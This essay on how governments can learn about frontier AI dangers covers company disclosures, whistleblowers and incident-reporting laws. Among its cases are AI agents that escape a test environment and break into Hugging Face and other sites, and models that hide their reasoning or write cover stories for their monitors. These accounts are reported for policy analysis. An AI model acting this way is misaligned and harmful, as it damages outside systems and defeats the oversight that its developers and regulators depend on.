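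Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the industry's claims, argued that companies want people to believe AGI is near because the belief supports their valuations, and that they had fooled many officials who lacked technical expertise. Companies do have that motive, but it doesn't make the forecast wrong. Marcus put the chance of AGI within two to three years at almost zero, partly because the latest models were disappointing and still made arithmetic mistakes. Less than two years later, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Buchanan's expectation of rapid progress has held up much better than the claim that progress was stalling, although the two-to-three-year period for AGI has not ended.

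Buchanan also became an interested source at some point. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* names Buchanan as an adviser to Anthropic but doesn't give a start date. That date would help readers weigh the interview, and Buchanan or Anthropic could easily supply it.

### What companies say about China

Companies' claims about foreign rivals can be particularly persuasive because officials worry about China and the rivals are not there to respond. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that companies regularly argue against regulation by saying America must win an "AI arms race" with China.

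An early example came to light in April 2026. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) relayed a *New Yorker* report that Altman had told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". According to that report, Altman was seeking government funding for OpenAI, intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project, and one official called the claim a "sales pitch". The account came nine years after the conversation, and Altman may have been repeating a false rumour in good faith. Still, officials could check this claim more independently than most company claims, because intelligence agencies can look for a large state project in China themselves.

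American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have also accused Chinese companies of copying their models through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. This can be much cheaper than creating equivalent training data from scratch. Such an accusation combines several claims, some of which are easier to check than others.

The American company can use its records of accounts, payments and questions to show that someone collected answers on a large scale. An official should ask for the raw records rather than a summary, since the accuser holds all of them and chooses what to show. Linking the accounts to a particular Chinese company is harder if the buyers used intermediaries. Similar wording in the two models' answers is weak evidence, because the internet is full of chatbot output that any developer might have collected.

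The hardest thing to establish is how much the copying helped. A direct test would compare versions of the Chinese model trained with and without the copied answers, but only the model's developer could easily run that test. The American company has an interest in a high estimate, which would explain away its rival's success and strengthen the case for restricting that rival. An official could therefore accept that the copying took place but remain undecided about how much it mattered.

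### The weaknesses in cryptography

In late 2026, the public saw part of a private disclosure while it was still under way. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) called for immediately accelerating the move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reports that the agency cited disclosures by frontier AI companies. The government said in a separate statement the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

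Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic gave more detail in a joint statement on Anthropic's website (2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They added that the weaknesses did not affect the new post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

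This disclosure resembles the confidential warnings that worked best in Ding's model. It gave defenders a head start, and the companies had a good reason to keep the details secret. If the NSA has the methods, its mathematicians can test them without relying on the companies' assessment of their own work. But outsiders must rely on the statement. Without the dates, they also can't tell whether "promptly" meant days or months, or how close together the two discoveries were.

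A different finding from the same week shows how much publication helps. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on November 30 Anthropic announced another discovery by unreleased models, a theoretical attack on encryption standards built for the quantum era. Independent cryptographers soon said that the attack was not practical. Outsiders could not assess the weaknesses that the companies kept secret.

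The public also had fewer independent sources than it might have seemed. Caputo and colleagues describe the companies' and the administration's statements of December 5 as coordinated, and the White House circulated the companies' statement alongside its own. Both had good reason to coordinate, because conflicting messages earlier in the week had confused even security experts and rattled markets. But when two parties coordinate their statements, the fact that they match is not much evidence that they are true.

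The companies' own actions are more informative. Constantin (2026) also reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that both plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years sooner than they had expected. Such a change is expensive, which suggests that they take the weaknesses seriously. Outsiders can also verify part of it by connecting to the companies' web servers and checking which kinds of encryption they support.

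Outsiders cannot easily establish whether the companies reported everything they found. Officials could ask each company to list the cryptographic systems on which it had tested its models, including the tests that found nothing. Officials would then know which systems none of the companies had tested.

### Interviews on a schedule

Wasil and colleagues propose making such questions routine. A government agency would regularly interview researchers at the top three to five AI developers, perhaps every month. It would ask them which capabilities had impressed them most, how much AI was speeding up their company's research, what their greatest national security concerns were, and about the company's safety plans and culture. The paper cites nuclear security and aviation, where auditors already interview staff. It also recommends placing government auditors inside companies whose systems have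 major national security implications.

Asking researchers the same question regularly makes their silence more informative. If an agency asks a researcher each month whether a model has found a serious weakness in widely used software, the researcher has to answer, refuse or lie. In the United States, knowingly lying to a federal agency about something important can be a crime, so the answer is more credible than an informal remark. Asking every company the same questions also shows when one company's answers change or differ from the others'.

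A recent academic project suggests that the format is practical. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each, held in August and September 2025. The participants included current and former research scientists at frontier AI companies. The interviewers asked three sets of questions, on the automation of AI research, on how companies and others might respond, and on risks and governance. They promised the participants anonymity. People might be less forthcoming with a government interviewer, especially if the agency also had power over their employer.

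The proposal leaves important details open. If the company chose the interviewees or had a lawyer in the room, the interviews could become another company briefing. If the same official met the same researchers every month, they might come to share an outlook, so the agency would need to rotate its interviewers. Wasil and colleagues support the idea with hypothetical emergencies rather than a trial, so there is no evidence yet of how many dangers the interviews would reveal.

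In one of those emergencies, a few employees believe their company is about to let an AI system do research that threatens national security, but they don't know which official to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Scheduled interviews would bring an official to them, but they would still have to decide whether to reveal something their employer wanted to keep private.

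## Whistleblowers and public warnings by staff

Since 2024, current and former staff of AI companies have warned the public and governments through open letters, complaints to regulators, resignation posts and anonymous interviews. Most of these warnings combine observations from work with predictions or opinions. Officials can do much more with the observations. For example, if an employee reports that a company skipped a safety review, an official can ask for the review. There is no document to request for a prediction that AI will escape human control by 2030, but the prediction does show what some of the people building AI believe.

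### OpenAI's exit contracts

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. He refused, risking nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The promise would have stopped former employees from criticising OpenAI even using public facts, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. After journalists reported on the contracts, OpenAI apologised and said it would remove the terms.

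In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the "Right to Warn" letter. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprints the text, which lists risks ranging from greater inequality to loss of control over AI systems. The signers asked companies to stop enforcing contracts that forbid criticism, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators, and not to punish staff who go public after other routes fail.

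Governments had already heard about the risks, but not about the contracts. These were easy to verify because they were written documents and OpenAI admitted to them. Any official who had been reassured by how few former employees criticised OpenAI now knew that the company had threatened to take away the shares of those who did.

In another disclosure that summer, narrower but just as solid, a former employee said Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before a joint safety board had approved it. US Senator Warren and Representative Trahan cited the account in a letter to Sam Altman. Microsoft first denied the account and then confirmed it. Because the employee had named a product, a country and a missing approval, journalists could question the company about specific claims. But the account came out more than a year after GPT-4's release, too late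 for any regulator to intervene.

Lawyers for OpenAI staff also wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, arguing that the company's contracts broke SEC rules. Other employees told the *Washington Post* that the company had rushed the safety tests of its latest model. Whistleblower Network News' *Following whistleblower disclosure senators demand answers from OpenAI* describes how five senators, led by Brian Schatz, then wrote to the company. In the letter, which Schatz's office published, they pointed out that OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers and asked whether it did the same for its own staff. They also asked whether it would let government agencies test its next major model before release. The senators could ask specific questions because of the employees' warnings, but the company could still choose how to answer.

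### A letter that the companies endorsed

Two years later, far more people signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on July 28. An early copy lists 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 a day after publication, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on August 2. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

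They wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which might make AI progress too fast for anyone to control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not propose a specific limit, so a company could endorse the letter without giving anything up.

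The letter described no new event or measurement. The companies had already released the most striking facts themselves, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts. Anthropic announced Mythos's hacking ability in April. In June, it called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development and disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code. A week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies.

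Officials learned that people at competing companies, including some who ran them, were willing to make the same public statement. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. An executive who would slow down only if rivals did too needs to know that those rivals are open to it.

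But the letter is weak evidence about how close the danger is. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, so their employees risked little by signing, and some may have felt they were expected to. The thousand signatures are not independent observations, because everyone agreed to the same text. The total also doesn't show how many employees saw the letter and declined to sign. An anonymous survey of every researcher at the companies, with a fixed set of questions, would have given officials more information about staff opinion.

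Some of the personal comments below the letter are more useful. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer with three years' experience testing AI capabilities, wrote that the recent pace of progress "has been a shock". Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, referred to two tests of how well AI agents can find and exploit software flaws. Officials could ask Rahtz which results surprised him and look up Song's tests themselves.

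### A resignation that alarmed Congress

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic after four months as a researcher, posted on X that people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that Coxon gave up his equity and that several current employees publicly backed him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

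Coxon had seen firsthand what his colleagues believed, and they confirmed it. He offered no new test result or incident to support the forecast that AI will kill everyone. The belief was also already public, since Altman and Amodei had both signed a 2023 statement that treated extinction from AI as a risk on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war.

Lawmakers reacted more broadly than they had to earlier staff warnings, according to a Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). Dozens of members of Congress called for action, proposing a select committee on AI, a mandatory "kill switch" and a pause on advanced AI. New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin asked former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at a hearing on October 5 alongside company representatives, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City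 hearing* (2026).

Some politicians were unmoved, including the senior Democrat on one House committee, who told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Giving up equity is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, and it counters the suspicion that he was promoting his employer's product. It is much weaker evidence that he was right, and four months is a short time to learn how a company's models behave.

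### The warning that stayed inside OpenAI

A much more specific warning did not reach the government in time. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on schedule. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes an October 29, 2026 letter to Altman in which 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, recounted the exchange, citing the *New York Times*.

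This was a first-hand account of a company practice, and an official could have acted on it by asking which tests OpenAI monitored and who reviewed the results. The account also seems to have been correct. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident with its new monitoring systems, they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The company built those systems knowing what had happened, so the replay can't show that ordinary monitoring would have caught the agents in July, but it supports the employees' view that the lack of monitoring mattered.

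Casar had already written to OpenAI about the incident, and the company replied on August 31 without mentioning the two warnings. This is selective disclosure, in which a source gives true information but chooses what to leave out. Casar could not have noticed the omission from the reply alone. It came to light only because employees shared what they knew and a newspaper published it.

### Why OpenAI fired three safety researchers

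At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Wang managed programmes for its safety team. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the non-profit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the incident independently.

OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of mishandling sensitive information. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear policy violations. It also said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It did not publish the evidence or specify what each person had done.

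The researchers replied in a four-page letter on October 8. They denied leaking concerns about the Astra model to a news site and denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access, and that colleagues would become afraid to speak.

Their accounts differ. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. Balesni said he had been negotiating a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning readable by humans. Koch and two co-authors wrote in an opinion piece, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), that OpenAI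 told Balesni he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations.

The House Democrats' letter says OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Disappearing messages would help someone hide a leak, but many people who work in security use them routinely. They also leave both sides with less evidence of what the researchers shared.

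Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. It would help to see the remaining messages, the exact policies, and how OpenAI has treated employees who broke the same rules but didn't work with outside safety groups. If it had let those employees off with a warning, its account would be less convincing. The lawmakers asked for some of this information, including what the three had shared and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else who raised safety concerns.

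Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. An employer can have both a legitimate and a retaliatory reason for a dismissal, so California law splits the burden of proof. Under section 1102.6 of the state's Labor Code, the worker must show that protected reporting contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the worker anyway.

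That rule may not help the three researchers, because the state's general whistleblower law covers reports to public authorities and to people inside the company, and METR and Redwood are neither. This gap will matter more as governments rely more on outside assessors, who learn much less if employees think a frank answer could get them fired.

### What staff told Axios in November

The sources for Mills's November 2026 story about unreleased models avoided that risk by staying anonymous. The story makes several kinds of claims, some of which deserve more trust than others.

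Some warnings describe events inside the companies. According to Mills, the most advanced models were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and some hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the humans monitoring them. These claims would be very valuable if officials could confirm them, and the tests should have left records. Officials could ask each company for its records of every test from the past six months in which a model left its permitted environment, along with examples of the deceptive reasoning.

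Other claims are predictions. One researcher told Mills that if companies keep making models smarter, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Sources disagreed about whether the problem has a technical solution, and some thought companies should stop training new models. Their disagreement suggests that even people with access to the models don't have decisive evidence.

Several employees also criticised executives, saying they had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared they would put profit first. Neither company denied the reported test problems, but both described decisions that bear on these criticisms. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. An official could check both statements against internal schedules.

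Mills describes the sources as familiar with the companies' internal debates, and some of those who discussed them worked elsewhere. A source could know a debate well without having seen the tests that started it. Mills doesn't say how many of the sources saw a model misbehave or read the test records, and may have had to omit this to protect them.

### Which reports the law protects

A worker who wants to warn a government about a danger has to find a law that covers the worker, the danger and the recipient. The main laws differ on all three.

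| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in California | A suspected breach of any law or regulation | In force |
| California SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to handle the most serious safety risks | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
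| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors and others with a work connection | A suspected breach of the AI Act | Applies to AI Act reports from August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792 and H.R.3460) | Employees who work on AI | A breach of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | Proposed |

California's general whistleblower law is strong for the reports it covers. LawAI notes that these are reports made to a government agency or within the company, and that the law forbids employers from adopting policies that prevent them. It matters more than most state laws because most frontier developers are headquartered in California.

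SB 53 added protection for AI workers. They can report to the state's attorney general, to a federal authority or to managers who can deal with the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported monthly updates, and share the reports with senior officers and directors every quarter. If this process had worked at OpenAI, the two employees' warning about monitoring should have reached the board, though it would not automatically have reached a government.

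In November 2025, the European Union's AI Office opened an encrypted online tool for anonymously reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. Legal protection for people who used the tool did not begin until August 2026. Until then, they had to rely mainly on anonymity, which is hard to keep when only a handful of people know about a problem.

The United States has no general federal law that protects private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has instead passed separate laws for particular industries, such as railways and food. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late August, Sayidali and colleagues wrote that the amendment was the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote but had not yet received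 one. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes whistleblower protections.

### When the danger is legal

LawAI uses a hypothetical case to show a gap in California's general whistleblower law. A company's tests show that its model can give extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon after some simple tricks to get around its safeguards. The company releases the model anyway, and a tester wants to tell the government. Unless the release breaks some rule, the law does not protect the tester from being fired.

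Trade secret law makes the tester's position worse. A federal statute gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If the release was legal, the company could sue the tester for passing on the test results. A broad non-disclosure agreement adds to the risk. A court might refuse to enforce it, but few employees will want to rely on that.

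SB 53 would probably cover this tester, because help with biological weapons is one of the dangers it lists. But a "catastrophic risk" under the law must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also arise in one of several listed ways, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The final law still doesn't cover a model that gives terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives, an example LawAI raised when commenting on an earlier draft. Nor does it cover an engineer on another team who discovers a danger by accident, because handling safety risks isn't part of that engineer's job.

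Under the proposed federal standard, a "substantial and specific danger", protection would depend on how serious the danger is rather than which law the company broke. Illinois already protects employees in every industry on a similar basis, and the standard has applied to federal government workers for decades. Teresa Chambers lost her job as chief of the US Park Police after telling a newspaper about a shortage of officers. In her case, a federal appeals court interpreted the standard by considering how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be.

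This test happens to favour warnings that officials can use. The two OpenAI employees identified a particular practice, the models it affected and a way it could lead to harm. They might have struggled to name a law the company was breaking, but they could probably have shown a substantial and specific danger. Coxon's warning described a far greater harm but named no model, failure or date before the end of the decade, so a court might well have found it too general.

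The standard can make it harder for workers to know whether they are protected. It is often unclear whether a company broke a law, but how likely a new technology is to cause harm can be much less clear, and a worker may have to decide whether to speak up before any court has ruled on a comparable case. The bills reduce this risk by requiring only that the worker reasonably believed in the danger, so a worker who turned out to be mistaken would still be protected if the belief made sense given what they knew.

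Legislators can also narrow the gap by making more kinds of dangerous conduct illegal. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that ignores its framework breaks state law, and any employee in California should be able to report that under the general whistleblower law. In the EU, developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks, so failing to deal with a serious danger may itself be a breach. But an employee who reports that a company has broken a voluntary commitment, such as the White House accord, is not reporting a violation of law.

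### The case for confidentiality

Companies have legitimate secrets. LawAI argues that if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could obtain a rival's model weights or training methods by hiring someone with access to them. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research. A detailed public account of a dangerous ability might also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

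These are good arguments against publishing the information, but they are much weaker against giving it to an official who can keep it secret. LawAI therefore recommends a government office or hotline experienced in handling sensitive AI information. Workers would know where to go, and the company could be confident that its secrets had not gone to a competitor. The law could even limit its protection to workers who use this confidential route.

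That last option would be risky if the office were slow or unwilling to act. Kokotajlo and the other signers of the 2024 letter accepted that staff should try confidential channels first, but wanted protection for those who go public if the channels fail. EU law similarly protects people who go public when the authorities haven't responded adequately in time, or when there is good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger.

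A company may also want confidentiality because some whistleblowers are mistaken or have a grudge, and an unfounded accusation can damage its reputation before anyone has checked it. Someone who works on one part of a model may not know about a safeguard elsewhere, and an employee who expects to be fired may hope that a complaint will prevent it. But a grudge doesn't make a report false, and people on good terms with their employer have less reason to complain. An official can ask for details that can be checked without trusting the whistleblower, such as the date of a test or the name of a file.

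Confidentiality also protects the worker, though less well than in most industries, because perhaps only a dozen people know the results of a particular test on an unreleased model. If a regulator asks the company about that test the day after a worker reports it, the company can quickly work out who might have talked. The regulator could reduce this risk by including the question in a longer routine request or by sending it to every developer.

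### Evidence from corporate fraud

Researchers have studied whistleblowing most closely in cases of corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who had revealed each one. Among those not revealed by the company's own management, employees revealed 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

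Of the employees who revealed fraud and whose names became public, 82% were fired, resigned under pressure or saw their duties change significantly. Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to come forward. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the federal government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of what it recovers, usually 15% to 30%. Health care companies bill the government constantly, so their employees can often use this law. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries.

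The reward may not explain the whole gap, because health care differs from other industries in more than the reward. The study also can't include undiscovered frauds. Still, the result fits the common expectation that more insiders come forward when they have less to lose.

Whistleblowers are also associated with stronger enforcement. Andrew Call and colleagues (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, combined government records of employee complaints with US enforcement cases over false financial reporting. When a whistleblower was involved, regulators began proceedings sooner, fines were higher and guilty executives received prison sentences about two years longer. Insiders may strengthen cases by supplying documents and explaining how the scheme worked, or they may be more likely to report the worst frauds, which would bring heavier penalties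 anyway. The researchers tried to account for differences between the cases, but couldn't assign whistleblowers at random.

Most whistleblowing reports never leave the company. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed more than a million internal reports from American public companies that used the same hotline provider. In a summary of the research, they wrote that companies with substantially more reports (one standard deviation above average) had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over three years. A large number of reports may therefore mean that staff trust the system and managers fix problems early. Alternatively, well-run companies may both encourage reports and get sued less.

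Some of this should apply to AI. Staff see problems before outsiders do, and the OpenAI cases suggest that they worry about retaliation. The findings on internal reports also suggest that regulators could ask how many safety concerns a company's staff raised last year and what the company did about each one. A frontier AI developer that reported no concerns should attract more attention than one that reported fifty.

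The evidence on enforcement applies less well to warnings about AI. Fraud is illegal, and investigators can compare a whistleblower's account with bank records and invoices. Many of these warnings concern legal conduct and harm that has not happened, so even a good investigation might end with experts disagreeing about how likely a disaster is.

Rewards would also be hard to copy, because a warning that prevents an accident produces no money to share. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. If the state gave 30% of that to the person who reported the violation, the reward would be $300,000, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo risked by refusing to sign OpenAI's contract. For well-paid AI staff, protecting the shares they have already earned may do more to encourage warnings than any reward that current fines could fund.

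Figures on AI whistleblowing should improve from January 2027, when SB 53 starts requiring California's attorney general to publish anonymised, aggregated information each year about the employee reports the office has reviewed. A low number of reports could mean that companies are handling problems well, that few people qualify for protection or that staff are afraid to come forward. To tell these apart, the attorney general could compare that number with the number of reports made through each company's internal channel and with an anonymous staff survey.

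## Reports that companies must file by law

If the law requires companies to report, a government can learn about a dangerous AI model without any employee having to risk their job. The law must specify who reports, which events count, how soon a report is due, who receives it and what happens to a company that doesn't report. A gap in one of these can make the others ineffective. For example, a 24-hour deadline doesn't help if the definition of an incident excludes the kind that occurs.

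### The training reports of 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the Commerce Department even if nothing had gone wrong. A company had to report if it was training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It also had to report how it protected the model from theft, who held the weights and how the model performed in safety tests. Owners of computing clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second had to report those too.

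The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industries that matter to national defence. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly and giving companies 30 days to answer its questions. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, and the department never finalised the rule.

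Companies had to report when they planned to train a model, so officials could have learned of it months before it existed. But a president can revoke a predecessor's order in a day. Legislatures created the reporting duties that now apply to frontier AI, so these are harder to undo, but they mostly begin when something goes wrong.

### Four laws and their deadlines

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains the California and EU rules to staff at AI companies. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) compares these rules with laws in New York and Illinois that take effect at the start of 2027.

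| Law | What a company must report | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from unauthorised access to model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer to get round controls | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Essentially the same | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | From January 2027 |
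| Illinois SB 315 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

The EU's Code of Practice, a set of commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have signed, sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Companies have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

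The rules differ most over stolen models. If a foreign government copied the weights of a frontier model, a company that had signed the Code would have 5 days to report it. Under SB 53, a company would have to report the theft only if it led to a death or injury, although such a theft might be among the most important things a government could learn about frontier AI.

California's incident rules cover any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵, but the company must also have put the model on the EU market. Such thresholds go out of date as efficiency improves. By Barnett's estimates of efficiency gains, a company could match a 10²⁶-operation model two years later with between 3 × 10²² and 10²⁵ operations. That model would fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. It would also fall below the EU's threshold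 at all but the slowest rates of progress, although the European Commission can designate a smaller model as risky on other grounds.

In California, the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. A 24-hour warning goes to a police or public safety agency suited to the danger. The public can also report incidents to the office, so the victim of an attack by an AI agent doesn't have to wait for the developer to report it. New York's reports will go to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, and the EU's go to the AI Office and sometimes to national authorities.

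SB 53's fines of up to $1 million per violation also cover failures to report. But the text that Kodama and Chen quote applies these fines only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a smaller frontier developer must report but faces no such fine for failing to. New York can fine developers up to $3 million for repeat violations. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, or $300 million on sales of $10 billion.

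The laws also require different amounts of detail. A California report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. Signatories of the EU Code must explain the root cause and the chain of events, send updates at least every four weeks until the problem is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

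California's reporting deadline runs from when the company discovers the incident, which can be long after it happened. In July 2026, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. If the tip had been a reportable incident, Anthropic could have reported it more than two months after the event and still met a 15-day deadline. A company with poor monitoring gets more time after an incident to report it, and may never discover some incidents.

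### Whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI took responsibility five days later, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). OpenAI's agents, built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful, unreleased model, had behaved unexpectedly during an internal test.

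California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara. The law's wording suggests this was because nobody died or was hurt and the damage was far below the $1 billion that SB 53 treats as catastrophic.

The clause on deception might have fit better, but only if the agents had deceived OpenAI itself in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The clause excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, but OpenAI was testing hacking, so the exclusion might not have applied. The company is the first to judge whether the agents' behaviour met the clause's conditions, and it has the evidence and may prefer not to report.

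Lawyers disagree about whether EU rules required OpenAI to report the breach. Fischer and Presta say the AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover it, since it caused no death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI had in any case signed the Code, which lists serious cybersecurity breaches, and it notified the AI Office.

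OpenAI made no formal report about two other incidents. Independent security researchers said that in May, OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. In the other, agents used a German-language website as an improvised chat forum. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly. An official who counted only formal reports would have recorded one OpenAI incident instead of three.

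### The EU's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Hugging Face breach happened shortly before the AI Office could do much about it. Companies had been required to report incidents to the EU since August 2025, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office could only engage with them informally until August 2, 2026. Two days before then, Commission officials told Reuters that they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacking incidents.

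The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models pose systemic risks received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents. The office found these insufficient and sent both companies further requests in October, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

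The Commission asked about more than the original incidents. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Such questions can reveal information that an incident report would not contain.

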